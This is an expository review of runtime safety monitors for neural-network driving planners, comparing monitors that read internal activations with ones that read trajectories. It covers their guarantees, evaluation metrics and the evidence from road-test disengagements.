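# Runtime monitors for learned driving systems: reading the network's internal state or the trajectory

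## What a runtime monitor is and which signals it can read

A runtime monitor is a program that observes other software as it runs and raises an alarm when that software is likely to fail. Avionics has long relied on such programs. In a self-driving car, the monitored software is often a neural network trained on examples. The monitor can read the numbers the network computes between camera image and decision, or the positions and paths of vehicles and people on the road, including the path the network proposes to drive.

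*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a runtime safety monitor as something that observes a machine-learning component in operation and flags the inputs or outputs on which the component is likely to fail. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies from many industries, uses a broader definition that also covers occasional inspection of a deployed system by an engineer. A car needs a monitor in the narrower sense, one that runs by itself and produces its answer while there is still time to brake.

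Testing before release does not remove the need for a runtime monitor. Naveed and colleagues argue that no test programme can cover every situation a learned system will meet, and that even subtle changes in operating conditions can degrade it. Koopman and Wagner, in their slides for *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), point out that the requirements for a learned driving system are implicit in its training data, so engineers have no written statement of correct behaviour to test against. The network's raw confidence cannot serve as a failure detector, because a neural network can give a wrong output with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

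### From camera image to planned path

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 8 metres per second with an instruction to turn left. An oncoming van, travelling at 10 metres per second, is 30 metres from where their paths would cross. The car runs an end-to-end planner, a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path. One widely studied example is *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which represents the scene as a set of vectors instead of a dense picture.

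The first layers of the network reduce images from cameras around the car to features, arrays of numbers that summarise what is in each region. The next stage projects the features from all the cameras onto a single bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down map of the surroundings with a vector of numbers in each cell. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of such planners, attributes the grid's popularity to its geometry, which puts lanes, objects and free space in one coordinate frame and so suits planning better than raw image features do.

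VAD extracts tokens from the grid. A token is a vector that represents one item in the scene (Jiang and colleagues call theirs "queries"). Each road-user token collects information from the grid through attention, an operation that mixes other vectors into the token with learned weights. One of these tokens comes to represent the van, and a small decoder uses it to compute the van's position, class and heading. The token then exchanges information with the tokens for other road users and for the map, and another decoder uses it to compute the van's predicted trajectories, which are several possible future paths, each with a probability.

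The car has its own token, which draws first on the road-user tokens and then on the map tokens for lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. VAD passes both results and the command to turn left to a small final network, which outputs the planned trajectory. Developers can also feed this network the ego state, meaning the car's measured motion, such as its speed, acceleration and turning rate. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) examined a version whose planned trajectory consists of six points covering the next three seconds.

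*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, the other planner that recurs in this literature. UniAD has the same flow from images to grid to tokens to path, but it also forecasts which grid cells other road users will occupy. At run time, an optimiser pushes the proposed path away from those cells. A monitor that reads UniAD's tokens reads a stage before this correction, so the path the car finally follows may differ from the one the tokens encode.

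A monitor can attach at any of these stages. The table lists the size of each signal in VAD if Advani and colleagues report it.

| Where the monitor attaches | What it reads | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 1,024 numbers, after averaging over the front camera's features | Internal state |
| Bird's-eye-view grid | 256 numbers, after averaging over the grid | Internal state |
| Road-user tokens | One vector for each road user | Internal state |
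| Plan token | 512 numbers | Internal state |
| Decoded predictions | Several possible paths for each road user | Predicted trajectories |
| Planner output | Six points, so 12 numbers | Planned trajectory |
| The car's own motion sensors | Nine numbers | Ego state |

### Signal, score and reaction

A monitor turns its signal into a score, usually one number for each moment of driving. If the score passes a threshold, another program reacts, for instance by braking or asking a human to take over. Xiong and colleagues treat the monitor and the reaction as separate components. This helps when reading results, because a monitor that scores well in tests can still do harm if the reaction is to brake hard on a motorway, while a crude monitor may be good enough if the reaction is only to slow down a little.

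The monitor is also separate from the component it checks. Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommended building autonomous vehicles from pairs of programs. In each pair, the "actuator" is the complex software that does the driving, and the monitor is a simpler program that tests whether the actuator's behaviour is acceptable. Because the safety burden falls on the monitor, engineers can use existing methods for certifying simple safety software, whereas there is no established way to certify a large neural network.

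Learned monitors fit this arrangement only in part. A small neural network that predicts failures from tokens is simpler than the planner, but it also learned from examples and has no more of a specification than the planner does. It also depends on the planner's perception. If the planner overlooks the van, there may be no van token for the monitor to read. A monitor that compares the planned path with the planner's own predictions has the same weakness, because an overlooked van has no predicted path. A monitor that takes the van's position from a separate radar avoids this dependence.

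### Two designs, and three ways of using trajectories

An internal-state monitor reads the features, grid or tokens that the network computes between input and output. It nearly always has to learn its scoring rule from data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Engineers write traditional safety monitors as explicit rules about quantities they understand, but they cannot interpret a rule about the activation of a particular neuron.

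A trajectory-based monitor reads positions and paths, which have units and a physical meaning, so its rule can be explicit. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can translate this requirement into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and its distance to the nearest obstacle. Under suitable assumptions, such rules allow formal guarantees. A trajectory-based monitor can also be a trained network that takes paths as input.

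The simplest trajectory-based monitors take road users' observed positions and motion and project them forward. Slides from Arizona State University describe a monitor of roughly this kind, which checks a car against agreed safe-driving rules and needs only coarse information such as speed, position and acceleration. At the junction, a monitor that projected both vehicles forward in a straight line would detect no danger. The car has not yet begun its dangerous turn and is still driving straight in its own lane, so on the projected paths it passes the van safely.

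That turn is already in the planned trajectory. A monitor that reads the plan can detect signs of trouble, such as a path that bends too sharply for the car's speed or changes abruptly from one moment to the next. But the plan alone gives no information about where the van is, unless the planner's response to the van has affected the shape of the path.

Other monitors compare the planned trajectory with the predicted trajectories of other road users. Suppose the plan puts the car in the van's lane three seconds from now. At 10 metres per second, the van covers its 30 metres in that time. If the planner predicts that the van will continue straight on, the two outlines overlap and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor misses this overlap if the planner wrongly predicts that the van will turn off first. Xiong and colleagues found that this dependence on predictions was a problem in practice.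 A plain overlap check was precise when it raised an alarm, but it could not rank the cases in which the predicted paths did not touch the plan, and these were the large majority.

An internal-state monitor might do better in this case. The van's token could contain evidence that the planner's prediction is unreliable, even when the most probable path looks harmless. Whether tokens contain such evidence and whether a monitor can extract it are empirical questions.

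Papers on runtime monitors use the same terms for different things, so the numbers a monitor receives are a safer guide to what it reads than the terms its makers use. "State" can mean the activations of a network or the motion of a car. Dario and colleagues use "internal states" for what a model computes, but in their account of traditional monitors, the system's "states" include physical quantities that an engineer can measure. Advani and colleagues call the car's motion "non-latent model state", while others call it ego status or vehicle state. "Introspection" usually means reading activations, but the monitor in Kuhn and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used vehicle state and counts of detected objects. Ferreira and colleagues use "internal monitor" for one built into the model, so a separate program that reads activations is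 an external monitor in their scheme.

### Novelty scores and probes

There are two common ways to turn internal state into a score, and they measure different things. A novelty score measures how unlike the training data a representation is. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes an early version, which stores the on-off patterns of neurons that occur during training and rejects any decision whose pattern is not stored. Advani and colleagues used a smoother variant. They compressed the features of each training example to 128 numbers and fitted a probability distribution *p*, a mixture of bell curves, to the results. For a new moment with compressed features *z*, the score is −log *p*(*z*), which is high when the features fall where training examples were rare. Computing this score requires no examples of failure.

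A supervised probe requires many labelled examples. Researchers run the planner over recorded drives, mark each moment as a failure or not according to some rule, and train a small network to predict the mark from the planner's internal state, leaving the planner unchanged. Researchers choose this rule, called the failure label. One group may count any plan that strays more than two metres from what a human driver did, while another counts only plans that would hit someone.

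The difference matters because a planner can drive well on unusual inputs and fail on familiar ones. Light snow may be rare in the training data without affecting the planner's driving, while left turns across oncoming traffic may be common there and still go wrong. Ferreira and colleagues make this point and conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the training distribution from inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those on which the model fails. They call detecting unfamiliar inputs at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

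Advani and colleagues compared the two methods on identical features from LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the novelty score reached 0.729 and the probe 0.773. The probe did modestly better, but it needs labelled failures for training and may learn only the kinds of failure in its training set. The novelty score depends less on labels, although Advani and colleagues still used labelled failures to choose its alarm threshold.

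### Who has access to what

The choice of monitor depends largely on what a company can access. The developer of a planner has its weights, activations and training data, and can build any of the monitors above. A carmaker that buys the planner as a finished product often has none of these. It may receive the planned trajectory and perhaps a list of detected objects with their predicted paths, because the rest of the car needs them. Without both activations and training data, it cannot compute the kind of novelty score that Advani and colleagues used. It also cannot run a probe on internal state unless the supplier agrees to expose the activations. An outside investigator may have only a log of the car's motion.

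A monitor that reads the planner's internal state also needs ongoing maintenance. When the supplier retrains the planner, the meaning of each number in a token can change, and someone has to refit the monitor. The six points of a planned path keep their meaning across versions, but a learned monitor of those paths would still need rechecking because the planner may make different mistakes after an update.

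Researchers have more access than this. The code and models for both UniAD and VAD are public, so anyone can read every activation. Results on these planners therefore indicate how useful internal access is to someone who has it. They do not settle whether a buyer should pay for it, which depends on how well the buyer could do with outputs alone.

### How researchers measure a monitor

Most studies report two summary numbers. To see how they differ, suppose a monitor scores ten moments of driving, two of which are failures. The failures score 0.9 and 0.6. One of the eight harmless moments scores 0.7, and the other seven score below 0.6.

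AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. The two failures and eight harmless moments here form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all eight harmless moments and the failure at 0.6 scores higher than seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5.

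Average precision (AP) measures how reliable the alarms are. Moments are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, and at each failure we calculate the share of moments so far that were failures. AP is the average of these shares. The failure at 0.9 ranks first, so its share is 1/1. The failure at 0.6 ranks third, with one harmless moment above it, so its share is 2/3. The AP is therefore about 0.83. A random monitor's expected AP is roughly the share of failures in the data, which is 0.2 here.

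If each harmless moment appears ten times with the same score, failures become rarer, but the AUROC stays at 0.94 because the proportion of pairs in the right order is the same. The AP falls to about 0.58, because ten harmless moments now rank above the failure at 0.6, which drops to twelfth place and contributes 2/12. The chance level for AP falls to about 0.02. An AP therefore means little without the failure rate, and APs from two datasets with different failure rates are not comparable. Neither AUROC nor AP is calculated at a fixed alarm threshold, so neither measures how many false alarms a driver would get.

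### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Many of the numbers in this field come from *nuScenes* (Caesar and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of 1,000 scenes of city driving, each 20 seconds long. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how the dataset was made. Expert drivers drove two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore, each car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Annotators drew boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in two frames per second. The dataset's makers discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points because they judged that the object was probably hidden or far away. A failure label that relies on these boxes therefore cannot count a collision with an object that has no box.

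Humans did the driving in nuScenes, so a planner "failure" there is a plan that would have gone wrong according to the failure label, not an actual crash. Researchers call this an open-loop test. The planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but its proposal does not change the rest of the recording. Suppose the human driver at the junction waited for the van. A planner that proposes to turn in front of it gets a failure mark, but in the next frame the car is still waiting safely and the planner starts again from there, so its errors never build up. The recorded van also cannot brake for a car that pulls out, so some plans that count as collisions might not have caused one. Advani and colleagues therefore describe their open-loop collision and clearance labels as proxies for closed-loop safety.

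In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the planner sends it. Xiong and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, a simulator built around dangerous situations in which another road user blocks the way or approaches from the front or the side. A controller and a vehicle model carry out the planned path, then a neural renderer generates the images the sensors would record from the new position, and the planner uses them to plan again. Li and colleagues (2024) remark in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that closed-loop evaluation would be ideal because planning is so open-ended. It is also useful for testing monitors, because braking after an alarm changes what happens next, and a recording cannot show whether the braking would have prevented the collision.

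## What can be proved about each design

Unlike a test, a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has recorded. The available proofs for internal-state monitors mostly concern how far an input lies from the training data, while those for trajectory-based monitors concern where vehicles can be in the next few seconds.

### Activation patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes how to build a novelty monitor from the on-off patterns of neurons. The monitor reads a layer close to the network's output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. The layer's rectified linear units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and 40 bits can record the pattern of a 40-neuron layer.

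After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. For each class, such as "stop sign", they store the pattern of every image that the network classified correctly. A new picture of a stop sign often switches a neuron or two differently, so they also add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits. With γ = 1, the stored pattern 001 adds 101, 011 and 000. When the network later classifies a new image as a stop sign, the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the stop-sign set and warns if it is missing. Engineers store the set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that keeps the lookup fast but works for only about 200 neurons. In larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the decision.

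By construction, this monitor warns only when the new pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than γ bits. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it makes certification easier than a statistical claim would. A warning does not establish that the network has made a mistake.

Their experiments show that the monitor's warnings are only loosely connected to the network's errors. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. These figures mean that the monitor caught about 69% of all errors with γ = 0 but only about 16% with γ = 2. For stop signs, only 54.5% of warnings concerned errors even at the best setting. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks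 using Resolution Boxes* (2021) ties patterns more closely to errors by also recording the patterns that wrong decisions produce.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, deployed such monitors on a laboratory race track, where false alarms became a practical problem. The monitored network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle, and small changes in lighting over the day could push neurons across their thresholds and trigger warnings. Cheng therefore stored, for each training image, every pattern that a small change to the image could produce.

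The construction starts with a bound Δ on how much each number may change, either in the image or at some later layer. For every training example, the engineer computes a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on each monitored neuron's value under all changes up to that size, for example by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If *l* is above the neuron's on-off threshold, its bit is 1, and if *u* is at or below the threshold, the bit is 0. Otherwise, the engineer marks the bit "don't care" and the stored set includes both versions. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and *b* from 1.9 to 2.1. Its value lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so if the threshold is 0, its bit is "don't care". Interval arithmetic can overstate the true range, but this only makes the stored set larger, so the guarantee still holds.

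Cheng's lemma is that if the robust monitor warns about an input, no training input lies within Δ of it in every coordinate at the chosen layer. If one did, the new input's neuron values would fall inside the bounds computed for that training input, and the resulting pattern would already be in the set.

On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. It detected conditions missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, at roughly the same rate as before. At ten images per second, 0.125% would still mean a false alarm about every 80 seconds. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything.

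The lemma permits such monitors because it only rules out warnings close to the training data and does not guarantee a warning for every distant input. A very unfamiliar image can still produce a stored pattern, since a late layer discards most of the image and the enlarged set includes patterns that no training image produced. The lemma also does not guarantee that the network avoids collisions, or even that its outputs are correct. Cheng's construction stores patterns from all training inputs, including any that the network handled badly, so a left turn that resembles one of those inputs would not trigger a warning.

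### Time-to-collision and polynomial prediction

A monitor that reads positions can start by defining a collision as two outlines touching. The most common measure built on this definition is time-to-collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the shortest time until the distance between two road users becomes zero under a given model of their motion, or infinity if it never does, so the result depends on the model.

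The simplest model assumes that both road users keep their present velocity. Suppose a car is following a lorry, and the gap *d* between them closes at speed *v*. After time *t* the gap is *d* − *vt*, which reaches zero at *t* = *d*/*v*. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second reaches zero in 3.0 seconds.

Now suppose the lorry is braking, so that the closing speed also grows by *a* = 4 metres per second every second. The gap after time *t* is *d* − *vt* − ½*at*², and it reaches zero at

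*t* = (−*v* + √(*v*² + 2*ad*)) / *a* = (−10 + √340) / 4 ≈ 2.1 seconds.

The constant-velocity figure was too optimistic by almost a third, but it can also be too pessimistic. If the closing speed instead falls by 2 metres per second every second, the vehicles get no closer than 5 metres, yet the formula still gives 3.0 seconds to collision.

*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) extends time-to-collision to any number of derivatives. Its monitor needs no knowledge of the vehicle or its controller. It takes the last few measured states, spaced a time τ apart, and estimates speed, acceleration and so on from their differences. It then extrapolates the motion with a Taylor polynomial, a sum of terms in powers of the look-ahead time *s*. Time-to-collision is the case of degree 1, which uses speed alone.

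In the lorry example, measurements every 0.1 seconds would give gaps of 31.92, 30.98 and 30.00 metres. The last two differ by 0.98 metres, so the estimated closing speed is 9.8 metres per second. The estimate one step earlier was 9.4, so closing speed is growing by 4 metres per second every second. A polynomial of degree 2 then predicts contact after 2.13 seconds, while the true value is 2.11. The prediction is slightly late because it uses the average speed over the last tenth of a second, which is lower than the current speed.

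Henzinger and colleagues derive a bound on the prediction error with two parts. For a polynomial of degree *n*, the first part is

*B* · *s*ⁿ⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!

where *B* is the largest size that the next derivative, the one the polynomial leaves out, reaches during the look-ahead. The second part comes from estimating derivatives from past measurements and shrinks in proportion to τ. As printed, this second part does not grow with the look-ahead, which is safe only up to about one second. In the lorry example, an error of 0.2 metres per second in the speed becomes 0.4 metres after two seconds, while the printed term allows 0.2 metres.

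The bound holds only if the motion is smooth, meaning that its first *n* + 1 derivatives exist and are continuous. It also requires a value for *B*, which a monitor with no information about the vehicle does not have. A higher degree improves the guarantee only when the motion is gentle. Suppose a driver goes from no braking to 8 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds. For degree 1, *B* is the largest acceleration, 8, and the first part of the bound at two seconds is 16 metres. For degree 2, *B* is the largest rate of change of acceleration, 40, and that part grows to 53 metres.

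Henzinger and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of one-tenth-scale racing cars. The monitors had to predict, half a second ahead, when a car would come within 0.5 metres of the track boundary. For controllers that followed a planned line, the Taylor monitor caught 99.9% of unsafe moments and raised false alarms in 1.25% of time steps, compared with 95.4% and 3.81% for time-to-collision. Other controllers steered towards the widest gap, which made their paths jerkier. For these, the Taylor monitor still caught more unsafe moments than time-to-collision (99.3% against 80.8%), but it raised nearly three times as many false alarms.

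Neither method can predict the left turn at the junction before it begins. A monitor that checks the planned trajectory instead needs a model of where the van could be when the car reaches the junction.

### Reachable sets of other road users

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment. Engineers can compute a worst-case version using only physical limits. If the van is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 4, after three seconds it could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 metres further along its lane.

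*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses such sets to prove that a planned path is safe. The car begins with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. At each step, the planner proposes a new path that would leave another fail-safe manoeuvre available at the next step. If the path stays clear of every reachable set, the car may follow it. Otherwise the planner adjusts the path, in the worst case back to the previous fail-safe manoeuvre. By induction, the car always follows a path that has passed the check. The proof covers collisions and holds as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits. But a set covering 42 metres of road blocks many paths that would have been safe.

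*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds smaller sets from a learned predictor. For each road user and future time step, the predictor outputs several bell-shaped distributions over position, one for each possible course of action, along with the probability of each action. The method draws an ellipse around the centre of every distribution and sizes the ellipses so that together they contain a required share of the probability in the least total area. The monitor raises an alarm if the planned path enters any ellipse. The ellipses add a margin around the predicted paths that a plain overlap check lacks.

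Since the predictor may be overconfident, Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated the ellipses by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the size of a prediction region. For each of 35,220 recorded examples, they computed the factor α by which they would have to multiply the distributions' variance to bring the road user's true position just inside an ellipse. They then set η to the 95th percentile of these factors and used it to enlarge all later ellipses.

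If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its factor is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. It therefore has about a 95% chance of being no larger than η, in which case the ellipses contain the true position. This holds however poor the predictor is, but a poor predictor produces large ellipses. Even with five courses of action for each road user, η was 31.7 at the sixth and last time step, which made the ellipses about 5.6 times as long and as wide.

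The 95% is subject to sampling error because it depends on which examples were drawn for calibration. Vovk (2012) derived the margin for this error in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. With 35,220 independent examples, one can be 99% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5% + √(ln 100 / 70,440), or about 5.8%. (Chakraborty and colleagues print a minus sign before the square root, but Vovk's result requires a plus.) Consecutive frames of one drive are far from independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

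The guarantee also applies to only one road user at one time step. With 95% coverage at each of six time steps, the chance that the sets cover the whole path could be as low as 70%, if the misses never coincide. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of road users are easy to predict and the sets always cover them, while the other 10% are turning vehicles that the sets cover only half the time. Overall coverage is still 95%. Vovk notes that exact coverage for each individual case is usually not achievable. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) and similar work offer partial remedies. The paper lists several, including separate guarantees for chosen groups of cases, which could treat turning vehicles as their own group.

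Suppose one plan in 10,000 would lead to a collision. The 5% of cases that may go uncovered is then 500 times the number of collisions, so a guarantee of average coverage could hold even if a collision monitor missed every one. The guarantee limits how often road users leave their sets, but only experiments can show how many collisions are among those cases.

*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) states in general terms that the guarantee disappears when new data no longer resemble the calibration data. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on nuScenes drives in Singapore and using it in both Singapore and Boston. Because the recorded drives were safe, they created unsafe plans by changing the car's path so that it met another road user where the two had come closest. They also tried a fallback that compares each road user's observed motion with the prediction and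 switches to more cautious sets when they differ.

| Sets used by the monitor | Singapore: false alarms | Singapore: missed collisions | Boston: false alarms | Boston: missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own 99% region | 1.19% | 33.33% | 1.18% | 51.85% |
| Calibrated sets | 8.62% | 3.03% | 5.22% | 12.96% |
| Calibrated sets with fallback | 13.35% | 0% | 9.85% | 3.70% |
| Worst-case sets | 43.73% | 0% | 45.42% | 0% |

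Calibration made a large difference in both cities, but the calibrated sets missed about four times as large a share of collisions in Boston as in Singapore. The percentages are consistent with one miss in 33 cases in Singapore and seven in 54 in Boston, so this increase may be based on very few cases. Coverage was about 90% in both cities, so it fell short of the 95% target even in Singapore and did not reflect the extra misses in Boston. The worst-case sets missed no collisions in either city, but they stopped more than two in five safe plans.

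### Markov models learned from data

Reachable sets treat the future as a region. A monitor can instead learn how traffic situations tend to develop and compute the probability that one ends badly. A hidden Markov model does this with a finite list of situations, called states, and a probability of moving from each state to every other. The monitor cannot observe the state directly, so it infers the state from noisy measurements. In the benchmarks below, the states describe physical things such as vehicle positions, so these monitors belong with the trajectory-based ones even though their states are called "hidden".

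Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that a related monitor does not overstate safety on average if its model is conservative and its state estimates are well calibrated. They tested it on simulated water tanks. They also pointed out that when a model is learned from data, a finite sample leaves its transition probabilities uncertain, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about the real system.

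In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each transition probability. If vehicles in a certain position drove onto a runway in 20 of 100 simulated runs, an ordinary model would record a probability of 0.20, while an interval model might record 0.15 to 0.27. Given a sequence of measurements, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model that fits within the intervals.

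Two results support this monitor. First, if the true model lies within the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would report from the same measurements, because the monitor reports the highest risk over a group of models that includes the true one. Second, the intervals shrink to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the engineers have listed the right states and possible transitions. The first result's condition may still fail, because convergence in the limit does not ensure that the intervals contain the true model after any particular amount of data.

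In the experiments, the intervals mostly prevented underestimates of the risk. On a benchmark in which one robot tracks another, an ordinary learned model underestimated the risk for almost half of the measurement sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the relevant variables in a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, the interval model also underestimated the risk in a substantial number of cases. Large state spaces were also a problem. In an aircraft-landing benchmark with 10,760 states, every learning method gave results far from the ideal monitor's, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. City traffic with many road users would need far more states, unless engineers found a much coarser description that still kept the relevant variables.

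### Whether internal state holds more than the planned path

None of these proofs compares the two designs directly, but information theory allows one general comparison, between a planner's internal state and the path it computes from that state.

Let *h* be the internal state from which the planner computes its path, *c* the driving command and *y* the planned trajectory. In the basic version of VAD, *h* is the 512-number plan token, and a small final network computes *y* from *h* and *c*. Let *F* stand for whether the moment counts as a failure. The mutual information I(*F*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *F*. Since *y* is a function of *h* and *c*,

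I(*F*; *y*) ≤ I(*F*; *h*, *c*).

An ideal monitor, with unlimited data and computing power, loses nothing by reading *h* and *c* instead of *y*. It could run the final network itself to obtain *y*, then apply any rule that a trajectory-based monitor would apply to the path. The same result follows by the data-processing inequality, because a calculation cannot add information about *F* that its inputs lack.

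The difference between the two sides is I(*F*; *h*, *c* | *y*), the information about *F* that *h* and *c* add once the path *y* is known. The inequality guarantees only that this quantity is not negative, so it could be zero. The plan token might contain signs of uncertainty about the van that do not appear in the path, or it might contain nothing relevant beyond the path.

The argument also depends on what the monitor reads. It fails if the monitor reads *h* without the command, because the same token can lead to a left or right turn. It fails for UniAD's final path if the monitor reads only the plan token, because the optimiser later corrects that path using other inputs. It does not apply when the monitor compares the plan token with the predicted trajectories of other road users, because the planner computes those trajectories from different tokens.

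The inequality can fail for real monitors, which have limited data and can learn only a limited range of rules. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains the same information as its decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text. They define the "usable" information in a signal as how much a given family of models can improve its predictions by using that signal. Computation can increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information.

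The planner's final network may act as the decryption. For example, if a path bends dangerously whenever the product of two activations is large, a linear probe cannot represent that rule because it can only add up weighted activations. The final network has already multiplied them, and the result appears as a sharp bend in the path.

A more flexible probe could learn the product, but flexibility is a disadvantage when data are scarce. A probe with 256 units in its first layer needs 131,072 weights there to read the 512-number plan token, but only 3,072 to read the 12 numbers of the path. With few recorded failures, the larger probe can more easily fit coincidences in the training drives. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound rises with the complexity of the model family and typically falls with the square root of the number of examples,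 so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

A probe may perform poorly even if the internal state contains information about failure, and good performance does not show that the outputs lack that information. *SRP* (2026), which adds a simple learned alarm to the internal representations of existing planners, similarly cautions that its experiments do not rank internal against output-based information in general. An engineer needs to know how much the internal state adds to a monitor's other inputs, given the data and models at hand. Advani and colleagues found no statistically resolved gain when they added VAD's plan token to a monitor that already had the path, the command and the ego state.

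The inequality does not cover the ego state, which was also part of that comparison. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that processing does not increase information "in the absence of additional information sources". The car's motion sensors are an additional source unless *h* already encodes everything relevant in their readings. Suppose the first point of the planned path is 2 metres ahead and the car should reach it in half a second, at an average speed of 4 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, it will reach the point in about half that time unless it brakes extremely hard. A monitor that receives the measured speed can detect the mismatch immediately, but a probe on *h* can detect it only if *h* encodes the car's speed.

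## Road-test records: predicting when a driver must take over

A disengagement occurs when the safety driver of a test car takes the wheel or the car's software hands back control. Companies already record these events during testing, so a fleet of test cars collects many examples of real failures. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW used such records to train monitors that predict disengagements. Their studies are the main evidence on failure prediction from real test drives.

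### From disengagement to training example

Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), gives the fullest account of the data. BMW's development cars drove in a prototype autonomous mode on city streets and motorways around Munich for six months. The software disengaged automatically when the car violated a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. The safety driver took over when a situation looked too dangerous or complex. Kuhn counted both kinds of disengagement as failures and extracted 2,549.

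Kuhn labeled the ten seconds before each disengagement as a failure sequence. He then drew the same number of ten-second sequences at random from recordings without disengagements, which brought the total to about 14 hours. He cut every sequence into overlapping three-second samples and gave each sample the label of its sequence. A sample that ends seven seconds before a disengagement therefore has the same failure label as one that ends at the disengagement. Seven seconds is the longest warning these studies could measure, because the monitor needs the first three seconds of a sequence to make its first prediction.

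This selection makes the task easier than it would be on the road. Half of the sequences end in a disengagement, far more than in normal driving. The data also leave out the period from, say, 30 to 10 seconds before a disengagement, when trouble may be developing but a warning would be early.

### Vehicle motion and camera images

The first paper, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), used three months of driving. Its monitor took the ego state and the number of detected objects as input and predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Later that year, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues) combined ego state with camera images.

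In the version in Kuhn's thesis, the ego-state model reads five numbers ten times per second: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and turning rate. The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence step by step and carries forward information from earlier steps.

The image model takes four greyscale frames from the front camera, one second apart, and subtracts each frame from the next. This removes most of the unchanging scene and makes moving vehicles stand out. The three difference images become the colour channels of a single picture, which a standard image-classification network labels as failure or success.

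Each model produces a failure probability, and the monitor averages the two. This method is called late fusion because it combines the signals only at the end. Kuhn preferred it to training one network on all the signals, since such a network might rely on the images and ignore the weaker signals.

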